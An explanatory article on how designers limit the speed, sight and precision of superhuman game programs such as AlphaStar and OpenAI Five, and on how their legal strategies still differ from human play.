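# Legal but alien strategies: how superhuman game programs play when held to human limits

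## What it means to hold a game program to human limits

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chess and Go players take turns, so a computer gains little from entering moves quickly. In a video game, however, a program connected directly to the software can take in the whole battlefield at once and issue thousands of commands a minute. Designers therefore often handicap their programs, for instance with a cap on clicks or a delay before each reaction, so that a win has to come from judgement. Such a handicap is a *human-like constraint*, a limit that keeps some aspect of a program's play within what a person could do. Many programs under these constraints still play in legal ways that no strong human would.

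An extreme case of winning by speed comes from StarCraft II, a real-time war game. A hundred zerglings (small, cheap creatures that fight at close range) normally die when they charge twenty siege tanks, because each shell also hurts everything near its target. In April 2011 two hobbyists, Gadd and Blid, posted *Automaton 2000 micro bot*, an account of a script that won this fight with 19 zerglings left alive. The script identified which zergling a tank was about to hit and moved the others away from it before the shell landed. That took about 8,000 actions per minute (APM, the usual measure of a player's speed in real-time games). A reader on the forum Team Liquid called this impossible in real life.

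Players take turns in *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*, so they don't have to act quickly, and they win by eliminating all enemy units. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes a match in which the program had two soldiers left and its opponent had one. One of the program's soldiers was in position to shoot the enemy, but the other stood in the way. The program fired anyway, killing both its own soldier and the enemy, and won. A beginner could have entered the same command, but human players rarely do because they typically avoid harming their own side.

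A cap on clicks would have stopped the zerglings. It would have made no difference to the soldier.

### What a constraint can limit

Constraints can limit what the program sees, how fast it reacts, how quickly and precisely it acts, how much it calculates, and which strategies it chooses.

A person sees one screenful of the map at a time and has to scroll or click to learn more, while a program may receive a complete list of units with their positions and health. A designer can replace the list with the pixels on the screen, or limit it to what a player's screen would show.

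Limits on speed are usually a reaction delay or a cap on actions per minute (APM). Precision needs its own limit, because play at the same APM can differ greatly in difficulty. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined a ten-second burst in which the StarCraft professional Serral reached 600 APM, or about a hundred actions. Many of them were repeats of one command, which a player can produce by holding down a key. A program that issues a hundred different commands in the same time, each exactly on target, has the same APM but is doing something much harder.

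In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) measured several of these differences separately. Their programs played Capture the Flag in the shooter Quake III Arena from the pixels on the screen. The programs responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and their accuracy at tagging opponents was 80%, compared with 48%. People did better at long range, perhaps because they saw a sharper picture. When the researchers cut the programs' accuracy to about the human level, the programs won less often but still more often than the humans did. This remaining advantage could be partly mechanical, rather than entirely due to better judgement, because the programs still reacted faster.

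Calculation matters most in board games. Deep Blue and AlphaGo simulated future positions before they moved. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) compares this to giving a human extra boards and pieces to try out lines during a match, which tournaments forbid. A designer can limit calculation by capping the number of positions a program examines.

Limits on sight, speed and precision are *mechanical limits*. A limit on strategy would affect which moves the program chooses from those it can see, has time for and can carry out. The shot through the comrade is a matter of strategy in this sense. *Strategic strangeness* is how far a program's legal choices differ from those skilled humans make in the same situations.

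What a player can execute affects which strategies are worth attempting, so execution and strategy are hard to separate. In StarCraft II, Stalkers are ranged units that can jump short distances, and a unit called the Immortal eventually counters them. A person who keeps building Stalkers against Immortals is usually making a mistake, but DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar did it against the professional player MaNa and won. Irpan (2019) recounts that AlphaStar controlled its Stalkers so well that they gradually destroyed all the Immortals. He thinks this strategy may only be viable with superhuman control, in which case AlphaStar's odd choice of army resulted from its speed and precision.

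Irpan's proposed fix could also test whether a strange strategy depends on superhuman mechanics. Researchers would tighten the limits on short bursts of action, retrain the program, and see whether it has to learn something else. If it does, the strategy depended on mechanics, and if the strategy survives, speed doesn't explain it. The result would not be clear-cut, because speed can partly make up for poor strategy and vice versa, and Korzekwa notes that the limits of this trade-off are unclear.

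### Fairness and human-likeness

Handicaps serve two aims that people often confuse: to make a contest fair and to make a program play like a person.

Writing about fairness, Canaan and colleagues reviewed the famous matches in backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft and Dota 2, collected the complaints people made about them, and sorted the complaints into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the human and the program would need to share |
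|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form, such as pixels |
| Output | The same available actions, reaction speed and precision |
| Experience | The same amount of time spent playing |
| Knowledge | The same access to what others have compiled, such as opening books |
| Compute | The same computing power, however one measures it |
| Psychological | The same exposure to fear, joy and fatigue |
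| Common-sense | The same knowledge of the world, such as that dragons tend to be dangerous |

Canaan and colleagues do not include strategy in their list, but they call the list non-exhaustive, so they are not claiming that strategy is irrelevant. Their discussion still suggests a reason for leaving it out. Contests between humans regulate input and output, through weight classes for example, and treat most of the rest as skill. Players are praised for knowing more openings or keeping calm under pressure, and choosing a good strategy that nobody else would choose looks like the same kind of skill.

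They also consider a handicap for nerves, such as random errors in a program's evaluation at stressful moments, but reject it because it would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. The same objection could be raised against a limit on strategy. But they conclude that complete fairness would require something essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experience. Such a player would presumably choose human strategies too, so complete fairness would also limit strategy, though nobody intends to build such a player.

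Practical proposals limit how a program sees and how fast it acts, but not its strategy. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, his company's AI model, and the best human team at the battle game League of Legends. According to VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, the model would watch a monitor through a camera and react and click at human speed.

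Definitions of human-likeness are broader. Świechowski and Ślęzak quote one that requires "behaving in a manner that makes it indistinguishable from human players", and another that requires only the feeling that a human is in control. Both derive from Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a person from a machine by their written answers. Philip Hingston brought the idea to video games in 2008 with the BotPrize, a contest built on the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. These definitions automatically cover strategy, because a judge may use anything that reveals the machine.

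It is hard to say which humans the program should resemble. Children, casual players and professionals play very differently, and a program trained on all of them will tend towards an average that may match none of them. People also don't score perfectly on tests of human-likeness. In one study of *Street Fighter IV* that Świechowski and Ślęzak cite, the best human reached 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an adaptive bot reached 0.64. The game matters too, because in rock-paper-scissors even random choices are legitimate, which leaves a judge with almost no evidence.

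A program can also judge whether a player is human. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to separate humans from bots in *Tactical Troops*, using maps of the units and running totals for each player, including damage to the player's own side. They gave it no click rates or reaction times. It reached an F1 score of 0.92 (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) and recognised 81% of the human players. So the players' actions on the map revealed a lot about whether they were human, though those actions reflect aim as well as decisions. The result covers only one game and one method of building bots, and about 96% of the recorded matches had no human players.

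*Digital Player* (2025) aims to build game agents that are hard to recognise as machines and also make excellent decisions. These goals can conflict. Świechowski and Ślęzak observe that superhuman precision makes bots less believable, but that removing it often leaves them too weak to be believable.

Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that human play has no single set of shared features, only overlapping clusters, so it is easier to list and rule out what is clearly not human than to define what is. Lin tried this in fourteen games in DeepMind Lab, a 3D test environment, by penalising a program whenever it returned to a situation it had been in within the last eight steps. Unnatural motion such as camera shaking and spinning decreased in all fourteen games. Scores rose in five games and fell in eight, sometimes only slightly. In one maze game, however, the score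 fell from 16.6 to zero, a large loss for a rule that targets jittery movement rather than strategy.

### Measuring the distance from human play

People can disagree about whether a strong human would play a certain way, so they need something to measure. The usual tools start from a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For example, part of a policy might be to shoot 90% of the time and take cover 10% of the time when one enemy is left.

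An *imitation policy* is a policy trained to predict what human players do, which researchers use as a stand-in for human play. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes a network that first learned from records of anonymous human games. At that stage, it already beat "Elite", the strongest built-in opponent mentioned in the paper, in 95% of games. A simple way to check an imitation policy is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the program's first choice is the move the human played.

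In *self-play*, a program trains by playing against copies or past versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go this way without any human games. Pure self-play does not steer a program towards human habits, so it is an obvious possible source of strange strategies.

A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. In rock, paper, scissors, if both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can gain by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with that property is an *equilibrium*, whether or not people usually play that way.

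*Surprisal* is the improbability of a single move under a model of human play, in bits. If $\pi_H(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the human model gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, then

$$\text{surprisal}(a \mid s) = -\log_2 \pi_H(a \mid s).$$

A move that the model expects half the time carries 1 bit, and one that it expects once in 1,024 times carries 10 bits.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares whole policies. It is the average extra surprisal when one policy's choices are judged by another. For a program with policy $\pi_P$,

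$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_P \,\|\, \pi_H) = \sum_a \pi_P(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{\pi_P(a \mid s)}{\pi_H(a \mid s)}.$$

Suppose a position allows two moves. Humans play A seven times in eight and B once in eight, so A has a surprisal of about 0.19 bits and B has 3 bits. A program that tosses a fair coin between them has a divergence of

$$\tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{7/8} + \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/8} \approx -0.40 + 1 = 0.60 \text{ bits}.$$

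A program that always plays B has a divergence of 3 bits. One that always plays A still has 0.19 bits, because people sometimes play B. Only a program that copies the human proportions exactly has zero divergence. The divergence also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them for the coin-tossing program gives about 0.46 bits instead of 0.60.

Both measures are only as good as the human model they use. A model of average players will assign low probabilities to many of a grandmaster's moves. Neither measure accounts for move quality, so a blunder and a brilliant move can each score 10 bits.

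A program could see, react and aim no better than a person and still make moves to which a good model of strong human play gives low probability. A definition of "human-like" that covers only sight, reaction and aim is probably enough for someone who wants a fair contest, since such a contest is meant partly to reward original strategy. It is plainly incomplete for someone who wants an opponent that passes for a person. Audiences seem to expect that kind of opponent even when designers promise only a fair contest. Irpan argues that DeepMind's talk of human speed led viewers to assume that AlphaStar would look like a very good professional, and that they were angry when this "implicit contract" was broken.

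Completing the definition could also rule out welcome strategies. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from exploiting a loophole in the stated goal to finding a welcome new way of reaching it, and say there is no objective way to tell the two apart. Their example of a welcome solution is AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised Go experts. A rule strict enough to forbid the shot through the comrade might have forbidden that move too, if the rule were based on rarity alone.

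## StarCraft II: AlphaStar under a cap on actions

DeepMind tried twice to hold AlphaStar to human speed. The version it showed in January 2019 had a cap on actions so loose that AlphaStar still fought faster than professionals do. The version it described in October 2019 had a much tighter cap and a restricted view of the map, and a professional who had advised on the limits judged them fair. Another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, said in DeepMind's October announcement that AlphaStar still had "strategies and a style that are entirely its own".

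StarCraft II players collect resources with worker units, spend them on buildings and an army, and lose when they have no buildings left. Each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Players distinguish *macro*, running the economy and deciding what to build, from *micro*, controlling individual units in a fight, where speed helps a great deal.

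### January 2019: ten wins and a dispute about speed

In December 2018 AlphaStar won all five of its games against Dario "TLO" Wünsch and all five against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. TLO normally plays Zerg, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. AlphaStar received a list of everything its units could see anywhere on the map, so it never had to move a camera.

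When DeepMind announced the results in January, it argued that AlphaStar had not won because of its speed. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. TLO's figure means little, because he used rapid-fire keys that inflate the count. Five days later DeepMind added a note acknowledging this and conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

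MaNa's average is also misleading. Korzekwa divided the second game against MaNa into five-second stretches and found that he had both the higher average (270 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 180) and the higher peak (615 to 495). But MaNa peaked early, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar peaked in the battle that probably won it the game, where it picked off the weakest enemy units, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and kept its own army out of bad positions.

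To see how fast people act in combat, Korzekwa reviewed 15 tournament games between professionals, chosen to include unusually fast players. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. The higher combat peaks tended to include repetitive orders, such as training new units, and Korzekwa could not say with confidence that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM through fighting alone. One player won with a measured combat peak of 215. Against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, and in every win its fastest such burst was close to 500 or higher. Korzekwa judged by eye what counted as combat, so the numbers are approximate, but the gap is large and AlphaStar's clicks were also perfectly accurate.

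Irpan reports that viewers saw even higher bursts on screen, of 900 and sometimes 1,500 APM. According to *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a LessWrong forum thread, the writer Aleksi Pietikäinen found five-second periods above 1,000 APM. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the game's counter, which can register one command as several actions.

AlphaStar played under a cap on its actions per minute (APM). Irpan gives the limits as 600 APM over five seconds, 400 over fifteen seconds and 300 over a minute. The first limit allows 50 actions in five seconds, and a program could use all 50 in the first second. DeepMind also set the cap with human APM in mind, but human totals include many clicks that achieve nothing, whereas AlphaStar could make every action useful. A limit on average APM over the whole game would have been weaker still, because a program could act slowly in the quiet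 parts and quickly in fights.

Pietikäinen suggested, as Boing Boing reported, that DeepMind had to loosen the cap because AlphaStar had learned pointless clicking from human games, and those clicks would have used up its allowance under a tighter limit. A reader in the LessWrong thread objected that pointless clicks don't win battles. If AlphaStar was wasting its clicks, its high APM overstated its real speed, but if the clicks were useful, DeepMind had no bad habit to allow for. Pietikäinen's explanation works only if AlphaStar first needed the higher cap for wasted clicks and later learned to use the extra actions for real commands. This is possible, but the match replays can't confirm it because they show only the finished program.

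In its defence, DeepMind cited an experiment with two new agents, one with the whole-map view and one that had to move a camera as people do. Both exceeded a rating of 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, and the camera agent was almost as strong as the other. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions, and not through its click rate, its reactions or its view of the map. At most, the experiment supports the claim about the view, since that is what it changed. It did not test how the agents would play under a tighter cap on actions.

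MaNa then beat the camera agent in a live exhibition game. He kept moving a flying transport in and out of its sight, and AlphaStar responded by marching its whole army back and forth. On the StarCraft site Team Liquid, a reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) complained that the headline mixed two programs, one that went 10–0 with the whole map in view and one that went 0–1 with a camera. One game is weak evidence either way. The camera agent had also trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa points out that the agents that played TLO had about as much training as the camera agent and lost 94% of their training games against the later agents.

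### October 2019: tighter limits

David Choi (2020), who worked on AlphaStar's interface, explains the case for such limits in his master's thesis, *AlphaStar: Considerations and Human-like Constraints for Deep Learning Game Interfaces*. He argues that changing how a player interacts with a game changes the game itself. Chess depends much more on brute-force search when there is no clock, while a limit of one microsecond per move makes it mostly a test of efficient code, with almost no room for planning. Similarly, a StarCraft program that issues tens of thousands of commands a minute no longer faces the problem that interested researchers. Choi knew of no earlier work devoted to human-like constraints for game programs that learn with deep neural networks.

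*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the new version of AlphaStar, with a limited view, a cap on actions and two sources of delay.

AlphaStar now had to move a camera covering about one screen of the map. For enemy units outside the camera's view, it received little more than their owner and position, not their type, and cloaked ones did not appear at all. It could place buildings only within the view. But it still received a list of units instead of an image, and the list included details that people have to remember or work out, such as how soon an enemy unit can fire again. It could also select any group of its own units anywhere on the map. People do this less flexibly, by assigning units to a numbered *control group* in advance and pressing a key to recall them. AlphaStar picked targets from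 the same fixed grid everywhere, so its aim was better than a person's outside the camera's view and worse inside it.

The new cap allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. If DeepMind counted actions the same way in both versions, this was less than half the earlier limit of 50. One of these actions could combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game's counter registers as up to three actions. So 22 actions in five seconds could show up as almost 800 actions per minute. Moving the camera also counted as an action, so looking around left fewer actions for commands. The cap didn't spread actions evenly within the five seconds or limit their precision.

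Two delays slowed AlphaStar's reactions. In games against people, about 110 milliseconds passed between a frame of the game and AlphaStar's response to it. AlphaStar also decided in advance when it would next look at the game, on average 370 milliseconds later and sometimes several seconds later. If every gap were exactly 370 milliseconds, an average of 185 milliseconds would pass before AlphaStar saw a surprise, and about 295 before it responded. Uneven gaps make the average longer, but AlphaStar could choose shorter gaps during a fight.

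TLO had advised on these limits, and he approved of the result. In a statement printed by Vinyals and colleagues, he said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that when he did several things at once, AlphaStar no longer caught all of them. TLO was an author of the paper and so not an independent judge, but other evidence supports his view. In the summer of 2019, players shared replays of online opponents that they believed were AlphaStar. Korzekwa looked at some of these and found peaks of at most 380 APM, none of them in combat.

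The paper's own comparison of speed is a bit less reassuring. The game counts effective actions per minute, which leave out redundant clicks. AlphaStar averaged slightly more of these than human players with each race, for example 187 to 165 with Protoss. Its peaks were much lower than theirs, but people can reach very high peaks by holding down a key, and one human Zerg player reached 4,166.

AlphaStar played under these limits on Battle.net, the game's official online service. It used anonymous accounts, and its opponents had agreed to take part in the experiment but did not know which games were against a program. The final version played 30 games with each race.

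| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Won overall | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It was not clearly superhuman, though, because the same calculation gave TLO a rating of 6,334, slightly above AlphaStar's best. The anonymity also helped AlphaStar, because opponents could not study it and come back with a plan. Vinyals and colleagues say that the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. MaNa found his trick with the transport after losing five games to earlier agents.

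### More actions, weaker play

Vinyals and colleagues also ran *ablations*, in which they changed one part of the system and trained it again to see what that part contributed. In one series, they varied only the cap on actions. They measured strength with Elo ratings, set so that a program that never acts scores zero. On this scale, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent scored 418 and its "elite" one 603.

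| Cap, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

The paper converts ratings into a chance of winning with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)/400}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the ratings of the two players. The agent with the normal cap would beat the uncapped one about 59% of the time, and the one with a tenth of the actions about 73% of the time. Against the agent with half the actions, it would be a coin toss. Vinyals and colleagues write that reducing APM substantially reduces performance, which is true of large cuts, but AlphaStar could have given up half its allowance at almost no cost.

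Surprisingly, allowing more actions made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents refined their micro instead of learning diverse strategies.

The paper's explanation must be partly right. A player who may act faster can always choose not to, so extra actions can't hurt an agent that has learned to use them well, and the cause must lie in the learning. The mechanism the paper proposes is also plausible. According to DeepMind's October announcement, some strategies are easier to improve than others, and simple trial-and-error learning concentrates on the easy ones. The rest then look worse and worse because the agent no longer practises them. Faster clicking would make micro one of the easy things to improve, and the massed Stalkers of January 2019 look like what such a process would produce.

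But the ablation measured only the agents' strength, not how many strategies they used under each cap, so it can't show that they lost diversity. At least two other explanations fit the numbers.

The uncapped agent may have been rated below the others because the test opponents favoured the normal cap. They came mostly from AlphaStar's full training run, and so had presumably learned under that cap. The uncapped agent had trained against uncapped copies of itself, which prepared it for a different kind of fight. The training may also have been too short. The ablations used one map, one match-up and a fixed amount of training, and an agent with more options may need longer to learn to use them, so the uncapped agent might have overtaken the others with more time. Chance could also have played a part. Each rating rested on 11,000 games, which is enough to measure the strength of one trained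 agent precisely, but not to show how differently a second training run would have turned out.

The ablations also left out exploiters, the part of the system that did most to create variety. DeepMind trained the final AlphaStar in a *league*, a population of agents playing one another. *Main agents* tried to beat everyone, while *exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. In a separate ablation, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,824, a gain about twice as large as the loss from removing the cap. This makes it more believable that agents trained without exploiters lacked variety. It also means the cap may have mattered less in the full league, where exploiters kept beating agents that relied on one trick.

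The ablation gives some support to Irpan's idea that tighter limits would make AlphaStar learn something new, but only where the cap was too loose. Tightening the cap to half the allowance left strength unchanged, and tightening it further reduced strength. Very tight caps can also remove a skill without replacing it. In the forum thread *Looks like the Deepmind Starcraft AI relied on superhuman speed after all*, a reader cites Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, on early agents with very low APM, and says these bots never learned to micro.

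Within a certain range, a mechanical limit can probably push learning away from micro and towards strategy. There is no reason to expect the resulting strategies to be human, and a well-chosen cap could even make them stranger, because an agent that can't win by speed will learn whatever else wins.

### Inventions and errors

AlphaStar's best-described oddity is the number of workers it built. Professionals often stop before a base reaches its full mining capacity, because each extra worker brings in less than the one before. According to Irpan, the January version never stopped, even when this delayed its second base. The extra workers meant that AlphaStar could lose some to a raid and keep mining at nearly full speed. MaNa copied the idea in the exhibition game he won, which is very strong evidence that it was an invention and not a mistake. It also shows that the strategy didn't depend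 on superhuman speed.

AlphaStar's unit mixes are harder to judge. Its massed Stalkers may have worked only because of its micro (its control of individual units), as Irpan suspected. DeepMind also mentions agents that sacrificed two Oracles, a flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. To keep the league diverse, DeepMind gave some agents a goal of winning with more of a particular unit. If such an agent fills its army with that unit, the strange choice comes partly from the designers and not only from the agent discovering what wins.

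These examples come from the version with the loose cap. For the October 2019 version, the main evidence is professionals' comments. Kelazhur called the play "unimaginably unusual", attributed this to the league, and wondered how much of the game professionals had really explored. MaNa was excited that AlphaStar had developed different strategies from human players, but said he could still spot weaknesses. All three professionals quoted in DeepMind's announcement had advised the project, and DeepMind chose the quotations. Their impressions also varied. In January, MaNa had said that AlphaStar had "a very human style of gameplay", while TLO had said that it turned well-known strategies on their head.

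AlphaStar also made strange mistakes. Korzekwa describes several from the shared replays of the 2019 online games. The suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped themselves inside their own base with their buildings, crowded their army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit, and stuck with a plan after it had stopped working. Some of these mistakes may come from imitating human players imperfectly. Humans often wall off the entrance to their base but leave a gap, and a program could learn to put buildings near the entrance without learning to leave the gap.

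StarCraft players have to scout, sending units to find out what the opponent is building. AlphaStar may have failed to change plans because it scouted too little, or it may have seen what was coming and not adjusted. Either way, a good human player would have done better, so no rule is needed to prevent this kind of strangeness. More training should remove it, but might well have strengthened the habit of building workers.

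One of AlphaStar's oddities came from its interface. The Dutch player and commentator Lowko beat an opponent that had been behaving strangely, then watched the replay and found that it had used no control groups. Korzekwa knows of nobody who plays that way at a high level. AlphaStar didn't need control groups because its interface let it select units directly. The mechanical limits didn't cover this difference from human play, which was easier to spot in a replay than any strategy.

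### A pull towards human play

AlphaStar was never limited only mechanically. DeepMind also trained it to stay close to human strategies, in three ways that Vinyals and colleagues describe.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate people. DeepMind trained it on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%, then on 16,000 wins by players rated above 6,200. The resulting policy had an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, better than 84% of players. Every agent in the league started from such a policy.

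Second, as the agents later learned by playing each other, they were penalized when their action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The penalty was the KL divergence between the two.

Third, DeepMind rewarded the main agents for copying particular human games. It would take the player's *build order*, here the first 20 units and buildings, from a recorded game, and a list of everything the player had built or researched by the end. The agent's reward was higher the more closely it matched these. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, and in games on Battle.net AlphaStar was free to choose its own strategy.

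DeepMind did this to make AlphaStar stronger, and human-likeness was mostly a by-product. Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of human data in another ablation, under the same simplified conditions as the one on the cap. An agent that learned without any human data reached an Elo rating of 149, far below the "very easy" built-in opponent. An agent that only imitated humans reached 936. Learning by play after imitation raised this only to 1,020 when nothing further pulled the agent towards human strategies. Adding the KL penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human build orders as well raised it to 1,540.

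Choi's thesis uses the Banshee to show why human strategies help so much. The Banshee is a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible and raid an opponent who lacks the right defences. To use it well, a player has to scout the opponent, put up a series of buildings, produce the aircraft, research its cloak, and then fly it skilfully. Doing all but one of these steps is worse than not trying. Records of human games contain the whole sequence, but an agent experimenting at random would almost never complete it and would be penalized for every incomplete attempt.

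Imitating people may also have restrained AlphaStar in some ways that the mechanical limits did not. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar could select and target units in ways that people can't, but say that it did not seem to exploit this, because it had started from human habits. They cite TLO's statement, but this is weak evidence because he only describes how playing against AlphaStar felt. AlphaStar did not use control groups, which shows that it did select units directly, though perhaps only in ways that a quick player could have matched.

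So much strangeness can survive a KL penalty because the penalty works on individual actions, and a game contains thousands of them, most of them routine. Suppose a program matches the human proportions exactly in 99 decisions out of 100, and in the remaining one always does something that people do once in 1,024 times. The divergence is 10 bits at that decision but only 0.1 bits on average, so a strange choice that wins games can easily be worth the penalty. A strange strategy may not need any rare actions. Building another worker is one of the most ordinary actions in StarCraft, and a program that never stops doing it may depart from human play only slightly each time.

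## Dota 2 and League of Legends: limiting reaction time

In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the battle game Dota 2. DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's actions, but OpenAI relied mainly on a delay. Its program took about a fifth of a second to respond to anything new, a little less than people take in laboratory tests. OpenAI thought teamwork mattered more than reflexes, but it did not limit how well the program's five characters worked together.

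In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Three paths called lanes connect the bases, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. Each player controls one *hero*, who earns gold and experience and grows stronger by spending the gold on items. Because a player controls one hero rather than an army, the number of clicks matters less than in StarCraft. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) call reaction time the key measure of dexterity in the game.

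### A delay of 217 milliseconds

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames per second. OpenAI Five observed the game and acted once every four frames, and the game ran for four more frames while the network computed each response. Because an unexpected event could happen anywhere between two observations, the program responded five to eight frames after it, or 167 to 267 milliseconds (217 on average). Berner and colleagues compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled tests, and think people are probably slower in a real game. The program's delay did not increase when more was happening, so its advantage was probably largest in crowded fights.

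The delay was once much shorter. In June 2018 OpenAI (2018) put the average at 80 milliseconds, and at 67 for an earlier program that played one against one. A month later OpenAI announced an increase to 200 milliseconds, "much closer to human level". The increase probably came from the four frames of waiting, since the average without them is 83 milliseconds, almost exactly the June figure. But Berner and colleagues explain the wait by computing efficiency, since it let the game and the network run at the same time instead of taking turns.

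OpenAI said it had seen no evidence that the longer delay changed how the program played. Lengthening the delay was the closest anyone came in Dota to Irpan's proposed test of tightening a limit to see whether a strategy still works. The evidence is weak because OpenAI published no measurements and was also adding heroes and lifting other restrictions at the time.

Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) quotes Johan "N0tail" Sundstein, the captain of the champion team OG, as unhappy that a machine could "out-reflex you over and over". But Irpan (2019) thought the reaction times in that match looked more believable. They could both be right, because a person can sometimes react in 217 milliseconds, but not every time, and five teammates can't all do it at once.

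### What OpenAI scripted and excluded

OpenAI wrote fixed rules for which items a hero bought, which abilities it improved, which items it kept ready to use, and where the team's *courier*, a unit that carries purchases from the shop, should go. The program learned the rest through about 45,000 years of self-play, according to OpenAI (2019). Unlike AlphaStar, it never learned to imitate recorded human games.

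The match against OG used 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items and effects that let a player control several units at once. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players and was not improving fast enough. OG had to choose from the same 17, so its players could not use much of what they knew about the other 100.

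The restriction also made choosing heroes simple enough to calculate. There are 4,900,896 ways to draw two teams from 17 heroes, and OpenAI computed the program's estimated chance of winning for each of them. A search through these estimates picked the best hero at every turn. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG chose an unorthodox line-up to exploit what it saw as the program's weaknesses.

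### Two games against OG and 7,257 against the public

OpenAI Five won both games against OG on 13 April 2019, in 38 and 21 minutes. Two games are a small sample, and Irpan notes that one ranking placed OG only about 11th at the time. But the program had also won all ten of its listed games against other professional teams since October 2018, some of which used preset or identical line-ups.

From 18 to 21 April anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Its 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. Without those games it won 4,075 and lost 42, a win rate of 99%. GamesBeat reports that the first human win came after 459 games, and that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said nobody had found an easy exploit.

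The public games are better evidence that the program's style was sound than AlphaStar's anonymous games are, because players knew they were facing a program and shared what they learned. But OpenAI later trained a second agent that beat the first more than 98% of the time, so some of the first agent's habits were presumably mistakes.

### What OpenAI left unlimited

Instead of a screen image, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values at each step describing everything its team could see, including each unit's health and exact distance from the hero. A person has to scroll and click to get the same information. Brockman defended this difference in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018), saying that map awareness is a basic human skill and that players have a small overview map to help them. Berner and colleagues also doubt that the difference seriously biased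 the comparison with people, but they did not test this.

The program also picked its targets from a list of units, so it could not click on the wrong one. It was worse at aiming at places on the ground. It rated the hero Earthshaker lower than people usually do, and Berner and colleagues attributed this to its trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities. The low rating therefore reflected, at least partly, the program's poor execution with Earthshaker rather than the hero's strategic value.

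Coordination doesn't fit neatly under sight, speed or precision. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes, each with its own memory but nearly identical inputs. In June 2018 OpenAI said that the copies had no explicit communication channel. The final design did let them share some information by pooling a quarter of each copy's processed input across the team. The pooled input could include a teammate's previous action. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the pooling helped.

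The shared training probably mattered more. Each copy had trained with copies of itself as teammates, so its teammates behaved as it would have in their place. Human teammates have to learn one another's habits and talk during the game.

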